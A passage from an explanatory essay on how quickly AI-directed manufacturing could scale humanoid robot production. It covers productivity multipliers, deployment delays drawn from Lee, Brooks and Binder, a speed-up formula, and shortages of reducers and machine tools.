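| Better-run organisations | 3x | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | 2x | People move to manual work when AI takes over their office jobs |
| Total | about 10x | The three factors multiply to 12 |

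The factors probably overlap, because the best firms tend to employ better workers. Some of the top firms' advantage may also come from newer machines, which an AI adviser cannot supply. Twice as many workers can make twice as many goods only if they have enough tools and materials.

A single industry could gain more than the economy as a whole, though, because it can hire from other industries. Robot makers could much more than double their workforce this way, as wartime aircraft makers did.

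Even a full tenfold gain would happen only once. Suppose robot production is doubling every year, and AI direction then adds a tenfold gain spread evenly over three years. Production would grow 4.3x a year for three years, then return to doubling. It would remain ten times as high as it would have been without the gain, a lead of 3.3 years. To keep growing at 4.3x a year, robot makers would need another tenfold gain over the next three years, from workers who were already close to their limits.

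In a fully automated economy, higher productivity can raise the growth rate permanently, because each factory can produce the next one sooner. But while humans still do the manual work, the economy eventually runs out of workers to staff extra factories.

Faster learning could also be a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, costs would fall as if makers had already built ten times as many. If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, that would cut them by about half. After that, each doubling would still cut costs by 20%.

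People might also refuse to work this way. Lee thinks AI could use cameras and earpieces to direct a whole society of humans a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but he hopes people would not put up with it. In *AI 2027*, very high pay attracts workers to the zones.

### The case for slow deployment

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He bases this partly on a forecast he got wrong. Six years before the discussion, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch orders at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that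 reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held it back.

A commenter on LessWrong calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, compared with 45,000 for the average American driver. A humanoid has many more parts that can wear out than a car does. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because of a motor in its elbow. Todd concluded that his estimate of hardware costs might be too low by a factor of two.

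Cotra's and Lee's views are closer than their forecasts. Cotra asked whether a steady yearly doubling in the number of adequate robots would be worth extrapolating. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth and falling costs are quite predictable once they have begun, but said that progress in making robots durable is not. He also said that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, and that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign he was wrong.

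His timetable is also faster than it sounds. Going from one prototype to 100 million robots in 20 years means growth of 2.5x a year, and reaching a billion in ten years means 7.9x a year. Those averages include the early years, when fast growth is easier because there are so few robots. If the 10 to 20 years began with 10,000 adequate robots instead of one, growth would average 1.6x to 3.2x a year.

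The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects deployment to take longer. He argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that making a product work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He says even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, though copying it costs nothing, and hardware takes longer. In 1987 he heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German freeway, and in 2012 he first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco alone.

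Humans did the engineering in all these examples. Much of the delay in self-driving cars came from the difficulty of writing software good enough to drive them, and superintelligence would probably improve software faster than anything else. Binder argues that AI able to do human work would spread more like skilled workers joining a company than like cars or trains. The robot makers in *AI 2027* also have less need to persuade cautious customers, since most of the zones' new manufacturing capacity is used to build more capacity. But they would still have to build supply chains and keep the robots working, and Brooks says people wrongly expect these parts of scaling to happen without effort.

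### Delays that AI can shorten

None of these speed-up factors is based on measurements of AI's effect on a real factory. Todd and Kokotajlo call theirs guesses, and the fast projects that Kokotajlo and colleagues cite had human managers. How much AI could speed up the ramp-up depends on how much of the delay is thinking and how much is physical work.

Suppose AI can shorten a share *p* of the time a project takes, and does that part *s* times as fast. If the steps follow one another, then

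overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the time AI can shorten | Speed-up if AI does that part 10 times as fast | Speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

The fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027* would therefore require AI to do about 90% of the work ten times as fast. Design, planning, paperwork, finding suppliers and tracing faults are good candidates for this. AI could do much less to shorten the time that concrete takes to harden, a ship takes to cross the Pacific or a toolmaker takes to build a large machine. Testing for wear is also slow. Engineers can run many joints at once under heavy loads, but such tests can miss faults that appear only after long ordinary use.

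Most of these delays can be partly avoided. Converting a car plant avoids much of the construction, and small parts can travel by air. Kokotajlo would accept robots that wear out after a year, which would need less testing. A new design might save the most time, if AI could replace scarce reducers with parts that are already plentiful.

Kokotajlo's first step, reaching a million robots a year in six months, is not absurd by these standards. At the density Denain and Rivière assume, making that many would take about 11 million square feet of factory space, or nearly four plants the size of Ford's in Louisville. It would be harder to double the world's supply of some reducers and use all of it for humanoids. Under human management, Laifual raised its capacity for strain wave reducers by 64% in the first seven months of 2026.

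Making a billion robots a year would require 2,000 times the present output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. Reducer makers would need vast numbers of new machine tools, and toolmakers would need more machines to build those. Binder expects machine tools to be in short supply at the start of a robot boom even if AI can do all human work. To get from a million robots a year to a billion in another six months, AI would probably have to invent either a robot that doesn't need these reducers or a much faster way to make them.
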